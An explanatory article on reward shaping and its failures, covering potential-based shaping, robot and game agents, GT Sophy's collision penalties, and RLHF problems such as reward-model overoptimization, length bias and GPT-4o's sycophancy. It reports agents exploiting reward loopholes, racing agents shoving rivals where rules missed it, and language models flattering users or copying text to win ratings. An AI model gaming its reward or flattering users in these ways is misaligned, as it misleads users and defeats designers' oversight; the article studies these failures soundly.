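The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The γ²Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). However long the episode, only the first and last situations affect the total extra reward. If the designer sets Φ to 0 wherever an episode can end, that total is −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change where it started, so the extra reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

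Klassen gives an example without discounting. A bicycle moves along a line of four positions, with a goal beyond the fourth. Every move between positions has a reward of -1, and the move into the goal has a reward of 100. To encourage moves to the right, the designer adds 3 points for each one except the move into the goal. In the potential-based version, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9.

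| Route | Original reward | With 3 points per move right | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move right | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One move left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| A loop: one right, one left | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| First position straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Ten loops, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the simple bonus, each loop earns a point and the bicycle can still finish afterwards, so one more loop always increases the total. With the potential, each loop loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything. Both versions give the same encouragement for a move to the right and differ only in the penalty for going back.

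In this example, every route to the goal gains 9 points from the potential, which does no harm because every episode ends in the same place. But if falling over also ended the episode, the bicycle could fall at the fourth position and keep 9 points for nearly reaching the goal. The rule that Φ must be 0 at the end prevents this by subtracting those points.

The factor γ matters too. Suppose training discounts by 0.9 per step, but the designer leaves out γ and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A loop then gains 3 points for the move right and loses 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for the move left, because the loss comes a step later. The net gain of 0.3 per loop could be enough to keep an agent circling if moving carried no penalty.

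### What the theorem guarantees

Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is best under the shaped reward if and only if it is best under the original. Klassen notes that the argument covers every policy, not just the best one. If one policy is 5 points worse than another from a given starting point, it is still 5 points worse after shaping. This is useful in practice because training rarely finds the best policy.

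They also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy the best one in some environment, so no other form is guaranteed to be safe if the designer knows nothing about the environment. Other shaping can still work. Popov and colleagues' staged reward breaks the rule by rewarding the arm on every step it spends in a good position. It worked, but they had to find its loopholes by experiment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

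The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. The ideal potential for each situation is the return the best policy would earn from there, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. Ng and colleagues used rough estimates instead. In a grid where the agent loses 1 point per step and a move succeeds 80% of the time, they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is about minus the number of steps left. In a version where the agent had to collect flags in order, they based the estimate on how many flags it still had to reach.

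A bad estimate can slow learning because the agent explores in the wrong places. Parr regards this damage as limited, since the best policy stays the same. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains that, for several standard algorithms, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as starting the learner with Φ as its first guess about how good each situation is. The shaping therefore influences where the agent looks first, but the agent can correct that guess through experience.

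The theorem also cannot correct a wrong original reward, because it preserves the best policy for that reward. If circling in the lagoon is the best way to score in CoastRunners, it will still be the best way after the designer adds a potential for progress around the course. NVIDIA's *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial on training small wheeled robots, gives a simpler example. The reward multiplied a robot's forward speed by a measure of how well it faced the commanded direction. When the command pointed behind the robot, that measure was negative, so driving in reverse made the product positive, and the robots learned to drive backwards. The tutorial says this may be acceptable, but a designer who disagreed would have to change the formula itself.

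A potential could have helped with some of the Lego failures, but perhaps not all. If the arm earned reward only for changes in the potential, it would earn reward for grasping the brick but not for continuing to hold it. A potential with the wrong reference point would still reward flipping the brick, but only once, and stacking would remain the best policy. The arm could still have learned the awkward grip, because a potential that gives all grips the same value would not favor one that allows stacking, and the arm might not discover the difference.

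### Tuning a running robot

Most robotics researchers do not use potentials. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested whether they should, using a simulated MIT Humanoid. They began with eight reward terms, but only two described the task, which was to match a commanded speed and rate of turning. The others discouraged jerky movements, strain on the motors and joints, and falls or collisions between the robot's own limbs. Any such fall or collision ended the episode and brought a 100-point penalty.

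The researchers adjusted these eight weights until the robot ran reasonably well, then held them constant. The robot still ran with its legs turned inward. The researchers think it learned this stance early because it made toppling sideways less likely, then kept the stance after it had stopped being useful. The robot often fell when turning at high speed.

To fix this, Jeon and colleagues added three more reward terms, for an upright body, a hip height of about 0.6 metres, and legs that pointed forward and moved symmetrically. They added the terms in two ways. The direct version rewarded the robot on every step for being in a good posture. The potential-based version used the same formulas as the potential Φ and rewarded only improvements in posture. Both versions straightened the legs.

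The potential-based version learned only slightly faster, but it was much easier to tune. The researchers varied the weight of each added term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With direct terms, a large weight made the robot favor good posture over running. The term for an upright body did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Performance changed far less with potentials, roughly as the theorem predicts, because the weight on a potential does not affect which policy is best. Results also varied less across ten training runs with potentials, with a variance of 0.946 compared with 1.905 for direct terms.

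Jeon and colleagues broke one of the theorem's conditions to get this result. They left γ out of the potential, although training still discounted rewards by 0.99 per step, because including it made learning unstable. One reason may be that the correct formula, which includes γ, penalizes the robot for staying in a good posture. A robot that holds a posture worth Φ = 1 receives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 on every step, while a robot in a posture worth 0 receives nothing. Over a whole episode the penalties balance the earlier bonus, but an algorithm that sees only short stretches of experience (here about 0.2 seconds at a time) may not learn this. The researchers accepted a weaker guarantee to get faster and more stable training.

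Potentials are also the wrong choice when the term describes something the designer wants for its own sake. The robot with direct terms ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while the robot with potentials ran at 0.639 metres. If the target height was only a hint to help learning, the second result is better, because the robot could find a height that suited running. If the robot has to fit under something, the height belongs in the original reward. Designers have to decide which terms are goals and which are hints, and this is harder when the formula is long. Brodeur, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars*, mentions a reward function at the game company Ubisoft that took almost 400 lines of code.

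### Three versions of a card-game reward

*Reward Shaping* (2026) is a hobbyist developer's log of every reward they tried on an agent for Slay the Spire 2, a game in which players fight monsters by playing cards. A fight typically takes 20–30 actions. The developer trained the agent on each version of the reward for an hour or two before deciding whether to replace it.

| Version | Reward | Result |
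|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Lost 98% of early fights and played almost at random |
| 2 | A small penalty for health lost, a small reward for each enemy killed | Won 40–50% of first-stage fights, but they lasted more than 40 turns instead of 5–6 |
| 3 | −2 × the share of health lost, −0.01 per turn, −1 for a loss, and 1 plus the share of health left for a win | Won 70–85% of first-stage fights in 4–8 turns |

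In the second version, the health lost on each step adds up to the health lost in the fight. The penalty therefore behaves like a potential based on health, and stalling until the monsters win should score badly. So the developer's explanation can't be quite right that the reward penalized health lost per step when it should have penalized health lost per fight.

Discounting is a more likely cause. With a discount factor of 0.99, damage taken 150 actions later counts only about 22% as much, so the agent benefits from delaying it. The developer also reports that the agent played useless cards to delay the end of its turn. This fits the explanation, although playing them would make each turn longer and would not by itself add turns.

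The developer added a small penalty per turn to discourage stalling. Taking 40 turns instead of 6 lowers the reward by 0.34 points. A winning agent loses 0.03 points for each 1% of health it loses, 0.02 immediately and 0.01 at the end. Without discounting, stalling that long would still increase the total reward if it saved more than about 11% of the agent's health. The developer also changed the reward for winning in the third version, so it is impossible to tell from the log which change stopped the stalling.

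### Pokémon Red

In Pokémon Red, players explore a world, collect creatures and train them to higher levels. The programmer Peter Whidden trained an agent to play it and described the process in a video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The video's chapters cover exploration, distraction, a reward for levels, and then a problem Whidden called "PC Trauma".

The reward for levels depended on the total level of the creatures in the agent's party. In a Pokémon Center, where players heal their creatures, the agent pressed enough buttons at a computer to put one into storage. The total dropped sharply, so the agent received a large negative reward. HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours* quotes Whidden explaining that one such loss made the agent avoid the whole building in later games.

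This is the reverse of the bicycle's problem, because Whidden's reward did penalize going backwards. The agent could in principle have recovered the lost points by taking the creature out again, but it never learned that the loss was reversible. A reward for changes in a total has the form of a potential, so the penalty need not have changed the best policy. A reward based on the highest total so far would have removed the penalty and, unlike the first bicycle reward, would not have rewarded the agent for repeatedly storing and retrieving the same creature.

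Whidden's agent beat the first gym leader, one of the game's main opponents. After 50,000 hours of play, it still could not get through the cave that follows, according to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*. Pleines, Addis and colleagues, including Whidden, trained an agent that passed the cave and reached the next city (*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). When they removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they still found weaknesses in the reward shaping.

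Other developers had trouble repeating this success. *PokeRL* (2026) describes agents that walked in loops to collect shaping rewards, pressed one button repeatedly, or wandered around a small area. The developers added loop detection, penalties for repeated button presses and a memory of places visited. Their agents also spun on the spot because of a bug unrelated to the shaping. A character needs one press to turn and a second to step, and the program connecting the agent to the game mishandled the double press.

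## How did the Gran Turismo team get an agent to race fairly?

Unlike the designers in the Lego and Pokémon cases, Sony AI couldn't define exactly what counted as success for part of the task when it trained an agent called GT Sophy to race against people in the game Gran Turismo Sport. The agent had to win without driving unfairly, and in racing, human judges called stewards watch each incident and decide who deserves a penalty. They accept some contact between cars, and their decision can depend on what a bump did to the other car afterwards. The data GT Sophy received from the game showed when two cars touched, but not who was at fault.

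*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the finished system. *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (MacAlpine, MacGlashan and Devlic, 2022) describes the failed attempts that preceded it. Because those failures were published, this is one of the fullest public histories of a single penalty.

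### The reward terms

GT Sophy chose a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake ten times a second. Its reward at each step was a weighted sum of the following terms.

| Term | Value at each step |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line of the track, or 0 while the car is off course |
| Off course | −(time spent off course) × speed² |
| Wall | −(time spent touching a wall) × speed² |
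| Loss of traction | −(slip ratio, at most 1) × (slip angle), summed over the four tyres |
| Passing | Metres gained on each opponent between 20 metres behind and 40 metres ahead; negative if the opponent gains |
| Any collision | −1 if the car touches another car |
| Rear-end collision | −(difference in velocity)² for each car it hits from behind |
| Unsporting collision | −1 if it rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or collides in a curve without having been hit from behind |

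The reward function for the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks, was slightly different. It alone included the unsporting-collision penalty, it had no penalty for losing traction, and its off-course penalty grew with speed instead of speed squared.

The team tuned the weights by hand for each track. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) gives the weights for a later Sony agent with a similar reward. That agent earns 1 point per metre of progress and 3 per metre gained on an opponent. It loses 6 points for any contact, plus 0.5 times the square of the difference in speed. Its penalties for cutting corners and hitting barriers have weights of 10 and 20. These two weights don't apply to the 2021 formulas, because the later agent's penalties grow with speed and the 2021 penalties grow with its square.

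Rewarding progress was itself a form of shaping. A fixed penalty per step would have been simpler, and Knox recommends it in some tasks because the return then has a plain meaning. According to a referee's report in Nature's *Peer Review File*, the first draft of the paper said that an agent trained this way did not learn to complete the track. Discounting may explain why. A good lap of the Maggiore track takes about 1,145 steps, and GT Sophy's discount factor was 0.9896, so at the start of a lap, anything that happens at the end is discounted to less than a hundred-thousandth of its value.

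The off-course penalty made agents faster and kept them within the track boundaries more often, so the team did not have to trade one against the other. With the penalty, agents driving alone on Maggiore averaged 114.47 seconds per lap and stayed within the boundaries on 98% of laps. Without it, they averaged 115.07 seconds and stayed within them on 90%. Collisions were harder to address because a driver who never risks contact cannot win.

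### Why progress alone taught the agent to follow

When rewarded only for progress, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent instead of passing it. In ten seconds at 200 km/h, a car covers about 556 metres. Moving from 10 metres behind an opponent to 10 metres ahead in that time adds only 20 metres, or about 4%, and a crash during the attempt could lose the agent far more distance.

At the later agent's weight of 3, the passing term adds 60 points to the same manoeuvre, making it worth 80 instead of 20. The agent loses points at the same rate when an opponent gains on it. Wurman and colleagues made the term symmetric to rule out loops like the circling bicycle's and to encourage the agent to defend its position.

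They tested the passing term in races between two teams of four. The teams share 39 points according to their finishing positions, so 19.5 is a draw. Against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy, removing the term appears to have cut the team's average score from 19.73 to 14.88.

The reward for passing also seems to have encouraged some bad tactics. J. Christian Gerdes, a researcher on self-driving race cars who reviewed the paper for Nature, noticed that three GT Sophy cars in one race were close together and had fallen behind the leaders. Gerdes suspected they were wasting time on badly timed passes because the reward's time horizon was too short. The discount factor supports his suspicion, since a reward ten seconds away counts only about 35% as much as an immediate one. An experienced driver will often follow a rival for much longer than that before trying to pass.

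### From too timid to too aggressive

The team began by penalising the agent for every collision it was involved in, even when the other driver caused it. The agent could reliably avoid the penalty only by keeping its distance. In the first tests against some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, the company that makes the game, it sometimes braked near other cars and gave way when they approached.

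To show this effect more clearly, the researchers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone. This is a reasonable way to earn a high return, because the agent gives up a few seconds of progress and then collects the full progress reward with no risk of contact. If this version used the passing term as published, the penalty for giving way was also limited, because the agent loses nothing more once an opponent is over 40 metres ahead.

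The researchers then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a model to judge who was at fault, but did not have enough labelled collisions. They wrote rules by hand instead, based on the data they had and on conversations with stewards. MacAlpine and colleagues report that under every version of the rules, the agent found ways to hit an opponent without being penalised.

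The team doesn't describe the individual loopholes, but the approach was fragile because if a rule misses one kind of collision, the agent can push a rival aside in that way and still collect the reward for passing. A rule that is right about 95% of collisions between human drivers could fail badly in training, because the agent has an incentive to cause more collisions like the other 5%.

The problem emerged just over a week before the first public event, in July 2021, when the latest agents raced some of Polyphony Digital's best drivers. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked too aggressively when opponents tried to pass. The team was warned that the agents would be thrown out of the event for poor sportsmanship. (In an interview for Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer*, Wurman, who led the project, remembered the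 warning coming two weeks before the event.) The agents' returns could not have revealed this fault, because the reward function did not count these collisions as offences.

### Three penalties added together

The team's main change in the last week was to penalise any contact again, but only slightly, and to add larger penalties for clear offences. One was for hitting a car from behind, and it grew with the square of the speed difference, so a difference of 20 km/h brought 16 times the penalty of 5 km/h. The other was the unsporting-collision penalty on Sarthe.

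The small fixed penalty applied regardless of blame, so the agent could not avoid it by making a collision look like someone else's fault. The larger penalties could be severe without encouraging the agent to avoid every car nearby, because they applied mainly to collisions it had probably caused. Lee and colleagues' agent earns 180 points for moving from 40 metres behind an opponent to 20 metres ahead, and loses only 6 for a step in which the cars touch. The small penalty alone would hardly deter it from a brief shove that gained a place.

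The team also changed the learning algorithm's settings that week, trained a new batch of agents and tested them to pick the best. An agent for racing in traffic took 7–12 days to train, so the team probably had time for only one round of training, although it could train many versions in parallel. Because of these other changes, the improvement before the July event cannot be credited to the new penalties alone.

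In the event, the GT Sophy cars received two collision penalties and one warning, and the human drivers received one collision penalty. MacAlpine and colleagues call this a happy ending. But the humans won by 86 points to 70, and the team told Nature's referees that GT Sophy had been "timid around other cars". Once, on Sarthe, it slowed down and moved over to let a rival pass. Michael Spranger of Sony AI told Digital Trends that people had called the agent too aggressive, and that it had then lost because it was not aggressive enough. The July patch seems to have removed the worst aggression by bringing back some of the original timidity.

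According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), the team had 111 days before the rematch in October. It enlarged the network, improved the training scenarios and the mix of opponents, and made small changes to the rewards. GT Sophy took the first two places in all three races and won by 104 points to 52. On Sarthe, where most incidents happened, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. GT Sophy had therefore become much more competitive but not noticeably cleaner, though two events are too few to measure a penalty rate.

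Later versions of the reward still combined a constant penalty for any contact with a more complex one meant to account for fault. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to write new rewards for the game, lists both among the terms that human experts had designed for GT Sophy by then. The off-course penalty had become stricter. In 2021 a car was off course only with three or more tyres out of bounds, and GT Sophy sometimes legally drove with two on the grass. Polyphony Digital wanted a better example of racing style for the public release, and in the newer reward one tyre out of bounds is enough.

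### Removing penalties and changing opponents

Wurman and colleagues tested the collision penalties by training agents without some of them. Each version raced in a team of four against four copies of the October GT Sophy, over ten seven-lap races on Sarthe. The researchers recorded the team's score and a rough count of "questionable collisions", meaning contacts that stewards might penalise.

Agents trained without the any-collision penalty were notably more aggressive, and so were agents trained with no collision penalties at all. Stewards and test drivers judged both groups much too unsportsmanlike. The first group is more informative because those agents still had the two penalties for clear offences. Their aggression supports the team's explanation that rules about blame leave loopholes when nothing else discourages contact.

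In a second experiment on Sarthe, the researchers trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents.

| Opponents in training | Result against the October GT Sophy |
|---|---|
| Only the game's built-in drivers | Middling scores and many collisions |
| Earlier agents that tended to cause accidents | Low scores, because the agents avoided other cars |
| A mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents | The best scores and the fewest unsporting collisions |

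The built-in drivers did not vary enough to prepare an agent for other opponents. An agent near one of the accident-prone opponents was likely to be in a collision whatever it did, so it learned to stay away, much as the first agents had.

Copies of the agent would not have been suitable opponents either. A person may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would, and an agent that has only raced itself will run into the back of their car.

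The published charts for these experiments plot the collisions without listing the numbers. The scale runs to 120 questionable collisions for the penalties experiment and 50 for the opponents experiment, which suggests that removing penalties led to more of these collisions than choosing the wrong opponents did.

### Why the contact penalty worked the second time

The team abandoned the penalty for any contact after its first tests but later relied on it in both public events. According to MacAlpine and colleagues, the penalty no longer made the agent too cautious because the agent had become better at driving near other cars and had trained against better opponents.

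The agent drove better partly because it received better information about nearby cars. One early version of its input gave the distance to other cars along as many as two dozen lines extending from its own car. This left blind spots and did not directly show how fast an opponent was moving. If an agent cannot tell whether the car in front is slowing down, it can avoid contact only by staying well back. The final version gave the position, velocity and acceleration of each nearby car. Larger networks, a better learning algorithm and practice in specific racing situations also helped.

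Suppose that a pass earns 10 points and a collision loses 30. For an agent that collides in half of its attempts, trying to pass is worth 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5 points on average, so it does better to stay back. If it collides in only a tenth of its attempts, each one is worth 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 7 points on average. The same reward function therefore favors attacking only for the driver who collides less often. Reckless opponents raise the chance of a collision for any driver, which again favors staying back.

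Of the two reasons, the effect of opponents has better support, because the team tested it directly but reports no similar test of whether driving skill changed the effect of the penalty. The size of the penalty may also have mattered. MacAlpine and colleagues describe the later penalty as small but don't give the weight used in the first tests. Wurman and colleagues report that simply increasing the penalty on Sarthe made the agent very timid, so they added the unsporting-collision penalty. Better driving had evidently not removed the problem, although it may have allowed a small penalty to work.

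The case does show that one reward function can produce quite different behaviour depending on the learner and its training conditions. Booth and colleagues found the same in their gridworld when they changed the algorithm or its settings. A penalty that a designer rejects after an early test may therefore suit a more capable agent, and one that works now may need retesting whenever the training changes.

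### Choosing the agents by hand

The team also shaped GT Sophy's behaviour by choosing which policies would race. Its skills kept fluctuating after it stopped improving overall, so a later policy might be slightly better at passing on a straight and slightly worse in a tight corner. The team saved thousands of policies and filtered them by measures such as lap time and collisions. The remaining policies took a set of driving tests, and a committee reviewed the results and videos. The best raced each other in a tournament and then raced test drivers at Polyphony Digital, whose opinions counted towards the final choice.

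Even with this process, the team did not find one policy that suited the whole October race on Sarthe. The start was crowded and chaotic, and the team tried many variations of the reward to find a policy that drove acceptably there without losing too many places. GT Sophy used that policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. The GT Sophy car that started in front still collided with a human driver in the first tight corners and fell to last place, but it recovered to win.

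One of Nature's referees objected that the project had relied on human expertise almost everywhere, including in the reward function and the choice of policy. The team replied that human judgement was necessary because nobody had defined sportsmanship precisely. However, choosing the best policy cannot explain the whole result. In the experiment that varied the opponents, the researchers used the last policy from each training run, and the agents trained against the mixed group still drove the most fairly.

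## What has gone wrong when the reward is learned from human approval?

The Gran Turismo team considered training a model to judge who was at fault in a collision, but did not have enough labelled examples. Companies that build chatbots have a similar difficulty, since nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. Instead, they ask people to choose between answers many thousands of times, train a reward model on those choices, and then train the language model to score well on it. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Practitioners have reported failures because people preferred the wrong answers, because the reward model predicted those preferences wrongly, and because the training code used a sound reward model incorrectly.

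### Fitting scores to preferences

The usual rule for turning the gap between two scores into a probability, introduced earlier, is called the Bradley-Terry formula. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, write it in the equivalent form

e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the two scores. Suppose they are 2.0 and 0.5. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 82%. If the person does prefer the first answer, training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the person prefers the second, training narrows the gap, and the push is about four and a half times as strong because the model had given that choice only an 18% chance.

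The gap in learned reward between two answers reflects how consistently people prefer one, not how much better it is. A trivial feature that nearly everyone slightly prefers can therefore raise the reward as much as an important one.

### Why quality rises and then falls

A reward model that predicts people's choices well can still be a bad training target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, explains that training can concentrate on answers whose quality the reward model overestimates. Those answers may have been rare or absent in the original comparisons, so people had little or no chance to reject them.

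Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the reward

r − β log(π/ρ),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, and ρ is the probability that the original model would have given it. If training makes an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

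The best policy under this reward multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β therefore means stronger optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that the third answer has a lot of, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The original model gives the three answers 50%, 49% and 1% of the time.

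| Penalty weight β | Best answer (0.9) | Middle answer (0.6) | Worst answer (0.4) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 79% | 19% | 2% | 0.83 |
| 0.005 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 0.64 |
| 0.002 | 0.2% | 0% | 99.8% | 0.40 |

Moderate optimisation helps because the best answer beats the middle one on both quality and reward. Stronger optimisation eventually favours the worst answer, whose reward is 0.02 higher than the best answer's, and quality falls below its starting level.

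Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

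They tested two kinds of optimisation, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The large model's score followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants for a given reward model. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The researchers chose the formula using n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the score followed a similar curve, d(a − b log d).

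This fall requires errors in the reward model that are larger or more systematic than ordinary random noise. Gao and colleagues show that if the small model's score were the true score plus such noise, selecting for high scores would still bring some improvement, though less than expected. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model kept apologising because this raised its scores, and training collapsed.

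Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the damage. The popular KL penalty did not change quality at a given distance from the original model in these experiments, so its effect was like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh human feedback as the language model changes. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, this slows the decline, but each round helps less. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes the same rise and fall in methods that skip the reward model and train directly on preferences.

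### A flipped sign and a taste for copying

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books. People picked the most positive and happy continuation out of four, and the reward was learned from their choices. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that someone reorganised the code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model earned most for the continuations people liked least.

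A reversed reward would usually produce gibberish, because gibberish scores badly. If the whole formula changes sign, the model is also rewarded for moving away from normal English. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and judging by the result, the two reversals cancelled out, so the model was still penalized for moving away from normal English. It kept writing fluently while it was trained toward the lowest possible rating. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else.

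The failure came from a coding error, and the reward model had learned people's preferences correctly. A less accurate reward model would probably have led to less offensive text. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. OpenAI suggested giving raters something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the production line.

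In the other task, summarising news articles and Reddit posts, the code worked but the ratings were a poor guide. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. They slightly preferred a simpler method, copying the first three sentences, to the model's summaries. The researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better.

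The researchers' explanation is that raters wanted to work fast, and checking whether a summary copies the source is a quick way to check its accuracy. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. That the raters wanted to work fast is an inference, but the copying model was more accurate when the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset. It got 26 and 29 right, compared with 6 and 6 for the original GPT-2.

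The team could have spotted its disagreement with the hired raters earlier from its own figures. When choosing among four continuations or summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the raters only 38% of the time on positive continuations and 46% on Reddit summaries. Guessing would give 25% on either task.

### Longer answers

Raters also tend to prefer long answers, and reward models tend to score them higher. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted the scores of 4,000 answers against their length and found a strong correlation. This could be harmless if longer answers were more informative, so Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the improvement from training came from longer answers.

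They sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers, training raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). Only 2% of the increase in reward came from better scores at the same length, compared with 27% for a set of dialogues and 53% for technical questions, where answers were already close to the maximum length.

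They then replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a fixed target length. On WebGPT, judges preferred the resulting model to the untrained one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may also favour length, but they were not judging on length alone, since picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model did not help on WebGPT (48%).

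Simple patches worked poorly. Subtracting points for length often stopped the reward from improving, and every patch that did allow learning still left answers longer than before training. Balancing the preference data so that long answers won no more often than short ones removed the correlation with length on WebGPT. But the reward model's accuracy there fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it seems to have relied mostly on length before the balancing.

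Later work found the same problem with other surface features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that such features had a correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. Training on extra pairs in which the answer with the feature was marked as worse reduced the mismatch by only 6.9% on average. Length bias has also persisted. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured correlations of roughly 0.27 to 0.47 between length and reward in models whose developers had trained them to have no such correlation.

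### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

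According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift worse. The company had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The post presents this as an early assessment and as the company's belief. It does not give the weights of the signals or any measurement of sycophancy before and after the update. It also does not report a training run without the thumbs signal, which would have been the direct test. The thumbs signal is a plausible cause, but the post does not establish how much it contributed or whether the update would have been safe without it.

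The post's account of the decision to launch is better supported, because OpenAI could reconstruct it from its own records. Results generally looked good on OpenAI's standard tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

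The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used as a reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings increases flattery, and the test then counts the increase as an improvement. The testers' impressions were the only evidence in the process that didn't depend on users' approval or on questions written in advance.

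OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change did not alter the trained model, and the rollback removed that model without correcting its reward.

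OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

Outside commentators welcomed the detail but objected that nearly all of these promises concern testing and release. In the post, OpenAI does not say whether it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward, reduce their weight, or change how it combines signals. Commentators also found it hard to excuse the lack of a test for sycophancy, since the risk was well known and fairly easy to measure.

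Later research suggests that approval ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 open development histories, from early training on text to release. The study gave each model a verdict on a moral question as its own first answer, then had a user disagree. It measured how much more often the model switched its verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark. In most histories, the models already gave way to the user before any training on preferences.

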